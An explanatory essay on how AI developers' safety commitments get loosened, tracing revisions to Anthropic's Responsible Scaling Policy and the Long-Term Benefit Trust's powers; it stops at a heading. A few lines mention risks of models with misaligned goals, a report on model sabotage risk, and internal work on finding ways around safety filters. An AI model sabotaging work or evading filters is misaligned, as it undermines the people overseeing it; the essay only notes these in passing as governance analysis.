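# How Binding Safety Rules on AI Developers Are Loosened

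## What binds an AI developer and how the binding can be changed

The safety rules on AI developers, the companies that train large artificial intelligence models, come from policies they publish themselves, corporate charters, contracts, permits, agreements with state officials, and law. All of these can be loosened, but some are much harder to loosen than others. The board of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, can rewrite the company's safety policy. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that ends only if both sides sign.

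A constraint binds a developer when someone else can enforce it, or when its author cannot change it alone. Some constraints are more binding than others. Loosening is any change that lets a developer do what the constraint would have forbidden, or skip what it would have required. The term is neutral, because some rules should be loosened.

### From published policy to statute

A constraint's strength depends on how many people outside the company must agree before it can be loosened, and on who can act on a breach. The list below ranks the main kinds by these two criteria, roughly from weakest to strongest.

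| Constraint | Who can change it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Published policy | The company alone | Nobody directly, unless a law stands behind the policy |
| Executive order | The president, or any successor | The president, through federal agencies |
| Corporate charter | The board and the stockholders together | Stockholders with a large enough holding |
| Contract | Both parties together | The other party, in court |
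| Permit | The agency that issued it, within its legal powers | The agency, which can suspend or withdraw the permit |
| Agreement with a state official | The company and the official together | The official, in court |
| Statute | The legislature, usually with a governor's or president's signature | An attorney general or agency, sometimes private plaintiffs |

A statute that no agency enforces can restrain a developer less than a contract with a customer who monitors compliance. Federal law can also override a state statute (preemption).

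The most important published policy is the frontier safety framework, in which a developer explains how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its most capable models. Developers first wrote these frameworks voluntarily, but SB 53, a California law passed in 2025, now requires large developers to write, implement and publish one. Frameworks required by this law are therefore no longer among the least binding rules.

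Executive orders rank low because they last only as long as a president wants them to. They instruct federal agencies and reach developers mainly through what those agencies buy, fund and regulate. Presidential memoranda are just as easy to revoke. In 2021 the Biden administration issued one that committed agencies to evidence-based decisions. Four years later, the Trump administration withdrew it and issued its own order on scientific standards (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, 2026).

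Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose charters name a public benefit. The Delaware Code requires their directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. Under the same section, directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the benefit, so the people the balancing is supposed to protect cannot sue over it. Stockholders can sue only if they hold enough shares. The Delaware Code's *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title* (2023) requires plaintiffs to own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth. For a company worth $100 billion, that means a $2 billion stake if the company is unlisted, but only $2 million if it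 is listed. An existing company becomes a public benefit corporation by amending its certificate of incorporation, as H2O, an open casebook platform, explains, and a later amendment can reverse the change.

### Four questions to ask of any rule

Four questions place a particular constraint more exactly than the ladder does:

1. Who can change the rule?
2. Whose consent does the change need?
3. What notice or reasons must the person changing it give, and to whom?
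4. Who can go to court?

A consent right is easily confused with a notice duty. A consent right lets its holder block a change by refusing to agree, while a notice duty only obliges somebody to tell an official or the public about the change, before it or soon after. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, for example, a federal agency generally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments from anyone, and consider them before it issues the final version, but commenters cannot veto the rule. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis by Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which roughly two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love attributes this to agencies acknowledging comments to build a record they can defend in court. If Love is right, a duty to give reasons is most useful when somebody can sue over bad reasons, and is of little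 use on its own.

### Formal and informal routes

A rule can be loosened formally, through the procedure set for changing it, such as a board vote or a new statute. An amendment rewrites the rule's text, and a repeal removes it. A postponement delays the date a duty starts, so the duty binds nobody until then. A waiver exempts one party or situation and leaves the rule otherwise in force.

Officials or companies can informally change a rule's effect without changing its text by reinterpreting a phrase, declining to enforce a duty, or letting the rule go out of date. Threats and inducements also count as informal, even when they lead to a properly conducted vote, because the pressure comes from outside the procedure. Inducements can be lawful and open. For example, TechCentral.ie reports that a campaign called Leading the Future assembled $100 million to back AI-friendly candidates in the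 2026 US midterm elections.

Political scientists classify such changes more finely. Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen listed types of gradual institutional change in 2005, and Mahoney and Thelen built a theory on four of them in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*. In displacement, new rules replace old ones, as when a developer withdraws its safety policy and publishes a weaker one. In layering, the old rule stays and somebody attaches a new one to it. Mahoney and Thelen's example is a school system that keeps its neighbourhood schools and adds a voucher option, which over time undermines those schools. An AI example would be a legislature that keeps its testing requirement and adds an exemption for models whose weights anyone can download.

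Drift and conversion change a rule's effect without changing its wording. In drift, the world changes and nobody updates the rule. Hacker, Pierson and Thelen (2015), in *Drift and conversion*, give the example of the US minimum wage, which is not linked to inflation and so loses value each year that Congress does not raise it. A law that covers only models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power will drift in the same way if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less. In conversion, somebody redirects a rule to a purpose its drafters did not intend. Congress passed the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 to break up business trusts, but corporations then persuaded federal courts that union organising was a "restraint of trade" under the act. A developer could convert a promise to test every model "before deployment" by deciding that use inside the company is not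 deployment.

Mahoney and Thelen argue that the type of change to expect depends on whether defenders of the existing rule can block change and how much discretion the rule leaves to those who interpret and enforce it. If defenders are weak, displacement is more likely when the rule leaves little discretion, and conversion when it leaves a lot. If defenders are strong, layering is more likely when the rule leaves little discretion, and drift when it leaves a lot. These are tendencies, and real cases will mix them. For anyone designing safeguards, this means a consent right can stop a repeal but not drift, because nobody needs consent to leave a rule unchanged while it goes out of date. To stop drift, the rule's defenders have to get it updated, and the other side may be able to veto the update.

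Informal change can also tighten a rule. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 created a deliberately weak commission on equal employment, but the commission's officials worked with civil rights groups and the courts to turn the law into one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world.

### The commitment problem and veto players

A party with good reasons to make a promise today may have better reasons to break it later, and people who foresee this will not rely on the promise. Economists call this the commitment problem. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) is the classic historical study, and it covers the credit of the English Crown. In 1604–05 the Crown extracted a "forced loan" of £111,891, nominally for one year, and in December 1609 it still owed £20,363.

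North and Weingast argue that wanting to borrow again may be enough to make a king repay in quiet times, but not when his survival is at stake. A ruler in an expensive war cares little about loans ten years off, and the one-time gain from keeping the money looks large. After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown could no longer alter its agreements without Parliament's assent, and over the next nine years government borrowing grew more than tenfold. The total is an imperfect measure of trust, because England was at war for most of those years and needed to borrow. But lenders also had to be willing, and under the earlier Stuart kings they mostly had not been. Parliament represented the holders of wealth, who stood to lose if the Crown defaulted, and its veto would have done much less if it had been indifferent to whether the Crown kept its promises.

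The reasoning fits in one line. A promise holds when

pF + R > G

where p is the chance of a penalty, F the size of the penalty, R the cost of the lost reputation, and G the gain from breaking the promise. Take an invented developer that has promised three months of testing before each release. Skipping the tests would gain it $60 million. The fine is $40 million, the chance of having to pay it is one in four, and the damage to its reputation would cost $55 million. The left side comes to 10 + 55, or $65 million, and the promise holds, narrowly. Then a rival announces a competing model, and early release becomes worth $90 million. The promise now fails. A regulator who wanted to rescue it with the same fine would have to push the chance of a penalty above 87.5%.

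This is crude because it assumes a single decision-maker who counts everything in money, and because nobody knows R in advance. It also covers only breach. A developer that can lawfully rewrite its promise risks no penalty for doing so, so only the risk to its reputation weighs against the gain. Similarly, when the dominant actor, the party with the most power over a constraint, also enforces it, that actor chooses p.

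Consent rights, by contrast, prevent a developer from rewriting the promise alone. The standard theory comes from Tsebelis (1995). *Decision Making in Political Systems* defines a veto player as an individual or collective actor that must agree before the status quo can change. Change becomes less likely as the number of veto players grows, as their positions move apart, and as each collective player becomes more united. People designing company oversight could most easily miss the point about positions. If a company adds an oversight body whose members think as the board does, it gains a veto player, but that body will block almost nothing the board would have let through.

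Veto players protect the status quo, whether that is a good safety rule or no rule at all. Entrenching a rule, which means making it harder to change than an ordinary rule of its kind, therefore makes it harder to weaken but also harder to fix.

### What research has found about company influence

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024 about which channels of industry influence mattered most in US policy. The experts came from government, research and civil society, and the researchers approached nobody then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose models. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence through academia in 10, and the management of information, mostly by withholding it, in 9. The social and technical status of industry figures and the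 media came up in 7 each.

Most of these interviewees worried about weak or absent regulation. Only three discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition at all, although the older theory of regulatory capture holds that incumbents seek heavy regulation to keep competitors out. Most did not think that industry had already captured US policy. They said less about enforcement, probably because no authority in the United States, Britain or the European Union was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. One did warn that each year in which old rules go unenforced against technology companies makes the lack of enforcement more normal. Rules can begin to loosen informally in this way.

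The study describes a past period, and its small sample of critics and observers can show which channels informed people noticed but not how well any of them worked. It also excluded private threats as less relevant to the United States. Its framework focuses on companies influencing officials, so it offers little on government pressure on companies.

AI lobbying has grown. Wei and colleagues cited a finding that industry hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023. More recently, Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted more than 3,500 lobbyists, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, who reported work on AI issues, though the advocacy group included data centres and autonomous vehicles in that category. Washington lobbyists took in almost $130 million for AI work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes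 Ahead*. These figures measure lobbying effort, and it is much harder to establish whether that effort changed any particular rule.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) tried to catalogue the conduct. It identified 27 patterns of corporate capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act, and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The most prevalent kinds were "narrative capture", such as the claim that regulation stifles innovation, and "elusion of law", which covers violations and contentious readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. Narrative capture matches the agenda-setting that came up most often in the 2024 interviews, while elusion of law is closer to conversion. Because the study relies on press coverage of major public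 events, it is far more likely to pick up public arguments than quiet decisions not to enforce a rule.

Tran and colleagues analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, and found little support for the idea that comments alone produce capture. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups supplied significantly more research and legal sources. This counts against the theory that well-resourced companies capture regulators by overwhelming them with technical material. The 2024 interviews also offer little support for that theory, since only one expert mentioned information overload. Neither result is much evidence about private meetings, which have no docket to analyse.

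### Telling correction from evasion

Some loosening corrects a bad rule. A test can become obsolete, or a reporting duty can take up staff time without producing useful information. A rule can also be bad from the start. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that lawmakers rushing to protect the public from AI may instead expose the public to regulatory capture, because officials who know they lack expertise seek it from the dominant technology companies, which have their own interests at stake.

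Wei and colleagues define capture as an outcome that is against the public interest and that industry influence brought about. Under this definition, lobbying by the company that benefits is not enough to condemn a change, since companies are sometimes right about what is wrong with a rule. Whether a change is against the public interest is hard to judge, because people want different things from regulation. The interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation, and only preventing harm came up in nearly every interview.

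A narrower criterion is the purpose of the rule. A change is a correction if someone who cares about that purpose, and gains nothing from the loosening, would still choose it, and an evasion if it makes sense only to those the rule was restraining. Nobody can observe this directly, but the content and timing of the change are evidence. A correction usually fixes a defect that outsiders can check, changes no more than the defect requires, and often adds a substitute that serves the same purpose. A developer that replaces an outdated test with a harder one months before its next model is ready has a good claim to be correcting its policy. The claim is poor if the developer drops the test in the week that a finished model fails it, even if the test was outdated.

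Mixed cases will be common, because the people who know most about a rule's defects are often the people it restrains. The yardstick also fails when the rule's purpose was wrong from the start, as with a licensing scheme that incumbents designed to keep out competitors. Someone loyal to that purpose would keep the scheme, so the case for loosening it has to rest on the public interest, which people will disagree about.

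## Anthropic rewrites its own safety policy

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and had issued nine versions by July 2026. The revisions matter beyond Anthropic. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI.

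The procedure for changing the policy has stayed much the same. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose a change. The board approves it in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can appoint some of the directors. The trust cannot block an amendment. Anthropic must also publish the new text and log what it changed. Up to version 2.2, it had to publish before a change took effect, but since version 3.0 it may publish on the day the change takes effect.

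Outsiders have no obvious way to enforce the policy in court, because Anthropic meets its duties under laws such as SB 53 through a separate compliance document. The Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy where its wording is unclear. The same small group therefore controls formal changes to the policy and much of any informal loosening.

### The promise to pause and the escape clause

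Anthropic (2023) built version 1.0 around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Each level paired a set of dangerous capabilities with the safeguards they required. If its models' capabilities outpaced its safeguards, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

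The exception was narrow: Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions in "a situation of extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it would soon cause a global catastrophe unless stopped. Even then, Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments and would make its case publicly as far as possible. Ordinary competition did not qualify. In a footnote on measuring a model's danger, Anthropic added that other companies' dangerous models would not make its own acceptable, citing the risk of a "race to the bottom".

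Version 2.0, of October 2024, widened the exception, which had previously required something like a rogue state, to cover a careless competitor. The wording remains in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if any other developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent measures and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the danger. It would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate, but it no longer had to consult a government first.

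The change was easy to miss because the clause was in a footnote to the amendment rule, and Anthropic left it out of its list of the version's most notable changes. The policy's opening still described a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

### Smaller changes before the first real test

Some of the other changes in version 2.0 brought the rules closer to what Anthropic was already doing. Anthropic disclosed on its website that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and that its tests in one area had not been designed to provide the safety margin the policy required. The new version extended the interval to six months and dropped the fixed margin. These changes look mostly like corrections, since Anthropic reported the lapses itself. Its explanation, that the short deadline led to rushed tests,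 is plausible, but Anthropic alone decided whether the lapses mattered.

The next two changes came just before the policy's first hard case, when Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025. ASL-3 combines protections against misuse for weapons of mass destruction with security meant to stop non-state attackers from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works.

In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the evaluations for ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model, so that it would always know where the next limit lay before it reached the current one. Version 2.1 of the policy (31 March 2025) dropped this promise. Anthropic explained that dangerous capabilities do not fall neatly into levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It recorded the removal in the policy's changelog but mentioned only the replacement in its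 website summary. The explanation is reasonable, but reconsidering thresholds is a much weaker duty than defining evaluations, and Anthropic dropped the stronger duty less than two months before it would have had to show that it had complied.

Version 2.2 followed on 14 May, and Anthropic activated ASL-3 later that month. The security standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new wording also excluded the employees best placed to steal a model, because it excluded every "sophisticated insider". Anthropic defined that term as anyone who has lasting access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access.

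Anthropic argued that the weapons threat it had in mind involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is likelier to result from a trick that defeats the filters than from theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights, so excluding them from the standard would barely change the risk. The argument is specific enough for outsiders to examine, which counts in its favour, but a single employee who posted the weights online would also give large numbers of people unguarded access. Anthropic also narrowed the standard only days before it had to meet it, which makes the change look less like a correction.

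### What version 3.0 changed

The comprehensive rewrite came on 24 February 2026, in the same week as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains two sets of measures. The first covers what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do. The second consists of recommendations for how the whole industry should keep catastrophic risk low, and Anthropic states that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

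Version 3.0 dropped the general promise to pause and a unilateral promise about security. Under version 2.2, a model that dramatically accelerated AI research would have needed at least ASL-4 security, strong enough to keep state-level attackers from stealing its weights. Williams and Freund equate this with Security Level 4 (SL4) on a scale by the research organisation RAND. Version 3.0 includes SL4 only in its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic did keep its promise to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections already in place.

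Anthropic also merged two thresholds for automated AI research into one. The lower threshold in version 2.2 was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. The higher one was two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, in a single year. Anthropic had estimated that pace by multiplying three yearly gains: 4.2 times from computing power, 2.8 times from more efficient algorithms and 3 times from improvements after the main training run. The product is about 35, so two years of progress is 35 × 35, or roughly a thousandfold gain in effective computing power.

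Version 3.0 kept only the higher threshold. The lower one would have required Anthropic to make a written case that it had reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals to acceptable levels. The timing was again awkward, because two weeks earlier, on 10 February, Anthropic had announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model did not cross the lower threshold. It admitted that this conclusion was getting harder to reach and required more subjective judgement than it would like, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model as a precaution.

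The burden of proof also changed. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it. Under version 3.0, the research threshold applies only once Anthropic determines that a model has reached it, so the safeguards are not required while that is uncertain.

Version 3.0 also added duties. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that estimates the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and tell the board and the trust afterwards. But if Anthropic judges the risk from the whole industry to be high and still goes ahead, largely because its own models add little to what rivals are already doing, both the board and the trust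 must approve. This gives the trust more power than it has over amendments to the policy itself.

The second addition is a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals that Anthropic grades itself on and does not treat as hard commitments. One goal was to develop an internal method for finding ways around its filters that worked at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for such discoveries. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The Roadmap can evidently lead to work being done, although Anthropic also chooses the goals.

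The third addition is a set of commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. The duty ends if it loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor at or near that level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it does.
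- If a competitor adopts a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

### A model crosses the research threshold

Suppose an Anthropic model doubles the speed of AI progress, state-level security is not ready, and a rival is a few months behind.

Version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to deploy or store a model only if the model was well short of the relevant thresholds, or if ASL-3 safeguards were in place and the model was well short of the thresholds for stronger ones. This model meets neither condition. Anthropic had never fully defined ASL-4, and its detailed instructions for what to do when safeguards fell short covered only ASL-3. They began with temporary substitutes that gave equal protection and ended with deleting the weights, and they also required a pause in training equally capable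 models. Applying these instructions to ASL-4 takes some inference, but the general rule points clearly towards stopping. Anthropic could avoid stopping by using the escape clause, but only if the rival was dangerously under-protected.

Under version 3.0, Anthropic has to carry out its own plan, which includes ambitious security research, central logs of AI development, tests of its models' alignment and an externally reviewed Risk Report. It may also have to delay, depending on the rival.

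| The rival | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Far behind | Delay until the safeguards are ready | Delay until Anthropic can argue strongly that it has contained the risk, or loses its lead |
| Close, with strong safeguards | Delay until the safeguards are ready | Delay until Anthropic matches the rival |
| Close, with weak safeguards | Delay, unless Anthropic uses the escape clause to lower its requirements | No duty to delay |
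| Close, with unknown safeguards | Delay, since Anthropic could hardly show that the escape clause applied | No duty to delay |

The two versions are most similar when the rival is careless, because Anthropic could have proceeded under either. They differ most when nobody outside the rival knows how good its safeguards are, which is probably the usual situation. The second commitment also requires strong evidence about every competitor at or near the threshold. If three had clearly shown they were careful and a fourth kept its practices secret, Anthropic would have no duty to delay.

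Version 3.0 does contain one obstacle that version 2.2 lacked. The trust could refuse to approve the Risk Report if Anthropic relied heavily on the rival's conduct to justify going ahead. That check's value depends on how independent the trustees are and on whether Anthropic acknowledges this reliance.

### Later versions, and the threshold in practice

Anthropic released four more versions by July 2026, with changes that both loosened and tightened the policy. Version 3.1, of 2 April, clarified that Anthropic may pause whenever it thinks fit, even where the policy does not require it. Version 3.2, of 29 April, tightened the policy. The trust can now demand an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers Anthropic chooses. Anthropic must also brief the trust regularly.

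Version 3.3, of 26 May, is harder to classify because it changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in two opposing ways. To reach it, a model previously had to help significantly with weapons far more destructive than Covid-19. Now the harm need only be comparable to Covid-19, which makes the threshold easier to reach, but the model must also be able to replace a scarce, world-leading specialist, which makes it harder.

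Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, requires Anthropic to disclose each redaction in a public Risk Report. It also lets the company restrict the fully unredacted report to 200 employees. Previously, all staff with regular clearance could read it, so fewer potential whistleblowers will see the whole report. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the material as reasons for the restriction.

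The same version narrowed the research threshold. Progress now has to reach twice the fastest sustained pace that Anthropic saw before AI contributed significantly to the research. The threshold does not apply if AI tools only keep progress steady while other sources of improvement run out, however much work the tools are doing. Anthropic argues that the threshold should catch the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady trend gives less reason to expect. A second test remains for models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost.

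The definition mattered within months. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining confidential data at Anthropic. Its main result, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, was that the models' benchmark capabilities had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR estimated, with considerable uncertainty, that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

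Five days later Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress. According to a document issued the day before, its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to count expected as well as observed acceleration. Only Anthropic could make the declaration under this policy, and if METR's suspicion about July is right, it did so about four months late.

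Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic then postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. The policy probably did not require either step. Chief executive Dario Amodei described the delay as a proactive step that no incident had prompted. He also said that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If so, Anthropic did not have the clear lead that triggers its first competitor-dependent commitment. It was evidently able to delay briefly on its own, but it could have cancelled the delay at any time without amending its policy.

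### Whether the rewrite was justified

Anthropic's main defence of version 3.0 is that a single company cannot solve a collective-action problem. Everyone might be safer if all developers slowed down, but a developer that pauses alone falls behind. The least careful companies then set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research at the frontier. Anthropic (2026) also said that the US political climate had turned against regulation and that its own thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, but that did not prove they were dangerous. Slower laboratory trials gave unclear results, and more powerful models existed by the time the trials ended.

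The problem is real, but it does not explain the whole rewrite. The escape clause already covered a reckless rival, and Anthropic conceded in version 3.0 that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. To show how hard the higher levels would be to meet alone, Anthropic quoted RAND's judgement that SL5 security is "currently not possible". But the minimum in version 2.2 was closer to SL4, so the quotation does not show that the existing requirement was impossible. It is still relevant, because Anthropic had warned that it might need more than the minimum.

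Conditional commitments also don't start a race to the top. If two developers both adopt Anthropic's second commitment, each must keep up its safeguards when both have strong ones, but neither has to do anything when both have weak ones. The commitment can preserve good behaviour, but it doesn't require any developer to be the first to strengthen its safeguards.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it at length. One of his arguments, as Williams and Freund summarise it, was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could force it into very costly measures or a pause. Later events fit this argument fairly well. Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had met the research threshold, by which time doing so no longer obliged it to stop. But it had activated ASL-3 in 2025 without being sure that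 its model needed it, so it did not always act on that incentive. Version 3.0 creates a similar incentive, because a developer that wants to proceed can still gain by arguing that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models.

Critics accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise. In October 2026, Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed the rewrite among his complaints about the company, objecting that Anthropic had abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei replied by listing costly decisions Anthropic had made, including delaying its Mythos model. Those decisions are evidence of good intentions, but they do not establish what the company had promised.

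Karnofsky calls the old commitments to pause "implied". That is fair for version 2.2 at the levels above ASL-3, where readers had to infer the pause from general rules, but wrong for version 1.0, in which Anthropic explicitly committed to pausing. But Anthropic also said in version 1.0 that it would revise the policy and explained how, and it followed that procedure. It withdrew the promise before the promise required a pause, which is different from breaking it. There is a stronger case that Anthropic let people believe the promise was firmer than it was, given where it put the escape clause. The abandoned promise to define ASL-4 evaluations comes closest to a broken one, because Anthropic withdrew it just before it was due.

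Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 and became more positive as they studied it. They think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment Anthropic would not have kept. They also value the Risk Reports and the Roadmap, though they note that both rely largely on self-reporting. They had already thought a pause unlikely, but they observe that under the old promise, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have done more damage to Anthropic's reputation. Little else deters a company from breaking an unenforceable pledge, so giving up the pledge made it easier to proceed. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting.

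They also suggest commitments that Anthropic could have made whatever its rivals did, such as minimum staffing or investment for the Roadmap's safety goals, or a board vote before it deploys models above a certain capability. Anthropic would lose little ground to rivals by making either commitment, so the collective-action argument is not a good reason to refuse it.

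## The trust that oversees Anthropic, and who could remove it

Anthropic's board approves every change to the company's safety policy, so whoever chooses the directors has indirect power over the policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose most of them. Its formal role in amendments is only to be consulted, but its power to choose directors could make it a stronger safeguard than that role suggests. This depends on how it uses its seats and whether anyone can take them away.

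### How the trust works

Only stockholders can elect, remove or sue Anthropic's directors, so the company's public benefit status does not make the directors accountable to the public. In 2023, Anthropic gave this as its reason for creating the trust, a stockholder with no interest in profit.

Anthropic amended its charter to add a special class of stock, Class T, which only the trust holds. The stock has almost no financial value, but it lets the trust elect and remove certain directors. At first the trust could choose one of five directors. That number would rise to two and then three as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. Stein-Perlman (2024), who obtained the charter from the State of Delaware, reports in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that the last step was due in November 2024. The board has since grown to seven seats, and the trust fills four of them.

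The trust is a Delaware purpose trust, so its trustees manage it for a stated purpose rather than for named beneficiaries. Its purpose, which the company shares, is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. It is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. The company picked the first five, and trustees now elect their own successors for one-year terms. They must consult the chief executive and the directors about each appointment but do not need their agreement, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by the company's outside lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman.

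The trustees can also ask for any information they reasonably need, although Anthropic may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidentiality. They must be told in advance about certain major decisions by the board, but this duty to notify them does not require their approval.

### What the trust can and cannot decide

The trust has no direct authority over staff. In 2023 an Anthropic spokesperson said the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. NDTV Profit found no such power in the 2026 prospectus. But the board appoints the chief executive, so the trust could replace the directors it appoints until a majority of the board was willing to dismiss him.

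In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, then took him back within days under pressure from staff and investors. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that it could. Hadfield seems right about the formal powers, but OpenAI's directors also had the formal power to dismiss their chief executive, and most of those who used it lost their seats.

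The trust's influence over safety policy is similarly indirect. The directors it selects could vote down an amendment to the policy, but they are not the trust's delegates and owe the company the same duties as the other directors. The policy gives the trust a direct veto only over Risk Reports that rely heavily on rivals' conduct.

The trust's majority also depends on filling all four of its seats on the seven-seat board. On 14 April 2026 Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust now made up most of the board. One of them, Jay Kreps, stepped down on 22 May, according to a tally of the trust's appointments by Kingston, a business ethics professor. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous reading of the charter then in force, reports that the seat was still empty in early October. With that seat empty, the board had three directors chosen by the trust and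 three chosen by stockholders, and the charter let the chief executive break ties. The trust had lost its majority after 38 days without anyone amending the rules, and it could have restored that majority by making an appointment.

### Three ways to change the trust

The trust agreement, the charter and the main contracts between the trust and the company all use the same amendment procedures, according to Morley and colleagues. There were originally three:

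- The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board. After that, the trustees would have been seeking consent from people they had chosen.
- A large enough supermajority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees.

Anthropic calls the last of these a "failsafe". It reasoned that a new kind of institution is rarely right on the first try, so stockholders needed a way to correct it. The required supermajority would grow as the company gained experience and its technology became more powerful.

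The charter that Stein-Perlman obtained in 2024 contains the thresholds. Stockholders could meet them in a single vote of all voting shares except Class T, or by winning separate votes among three groups.

| Votes needed | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Single vote: all voting shares | 75% | 85% |
| Separate votes: founders' common stock | Majority | 75% |
| Separate votes: Series A preferred stock | Majority | 50% |
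| Separate votes: other voting preferred stock | Majority | 75% |

The charter therefore confirms the commonly cited rise from 75% to 85%, but only for the single vote. It also required at least 75% of the board to support any amendment to the provisions on the trust. On a board of seven, that means six directors, including at least three of the trust's four directors. Stockholders could hardly use this procedure against the trust's wishes, especially since the trust can replace its directors.

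This does not fit well with Anthropic's description of a failsafe. Stein-Perlman suspected that the description referred to the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Two years later, loops found no clause in the amended charter that let other stockholders override the trust, and converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's own consent. Any override would have to be in the trust agreement. The 85% threshold may well apply there too, because the two documents were supposed to share their procedures. But the 2024 charter is weak evidence for a rule in a different document after an IPO.

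### The founders' share

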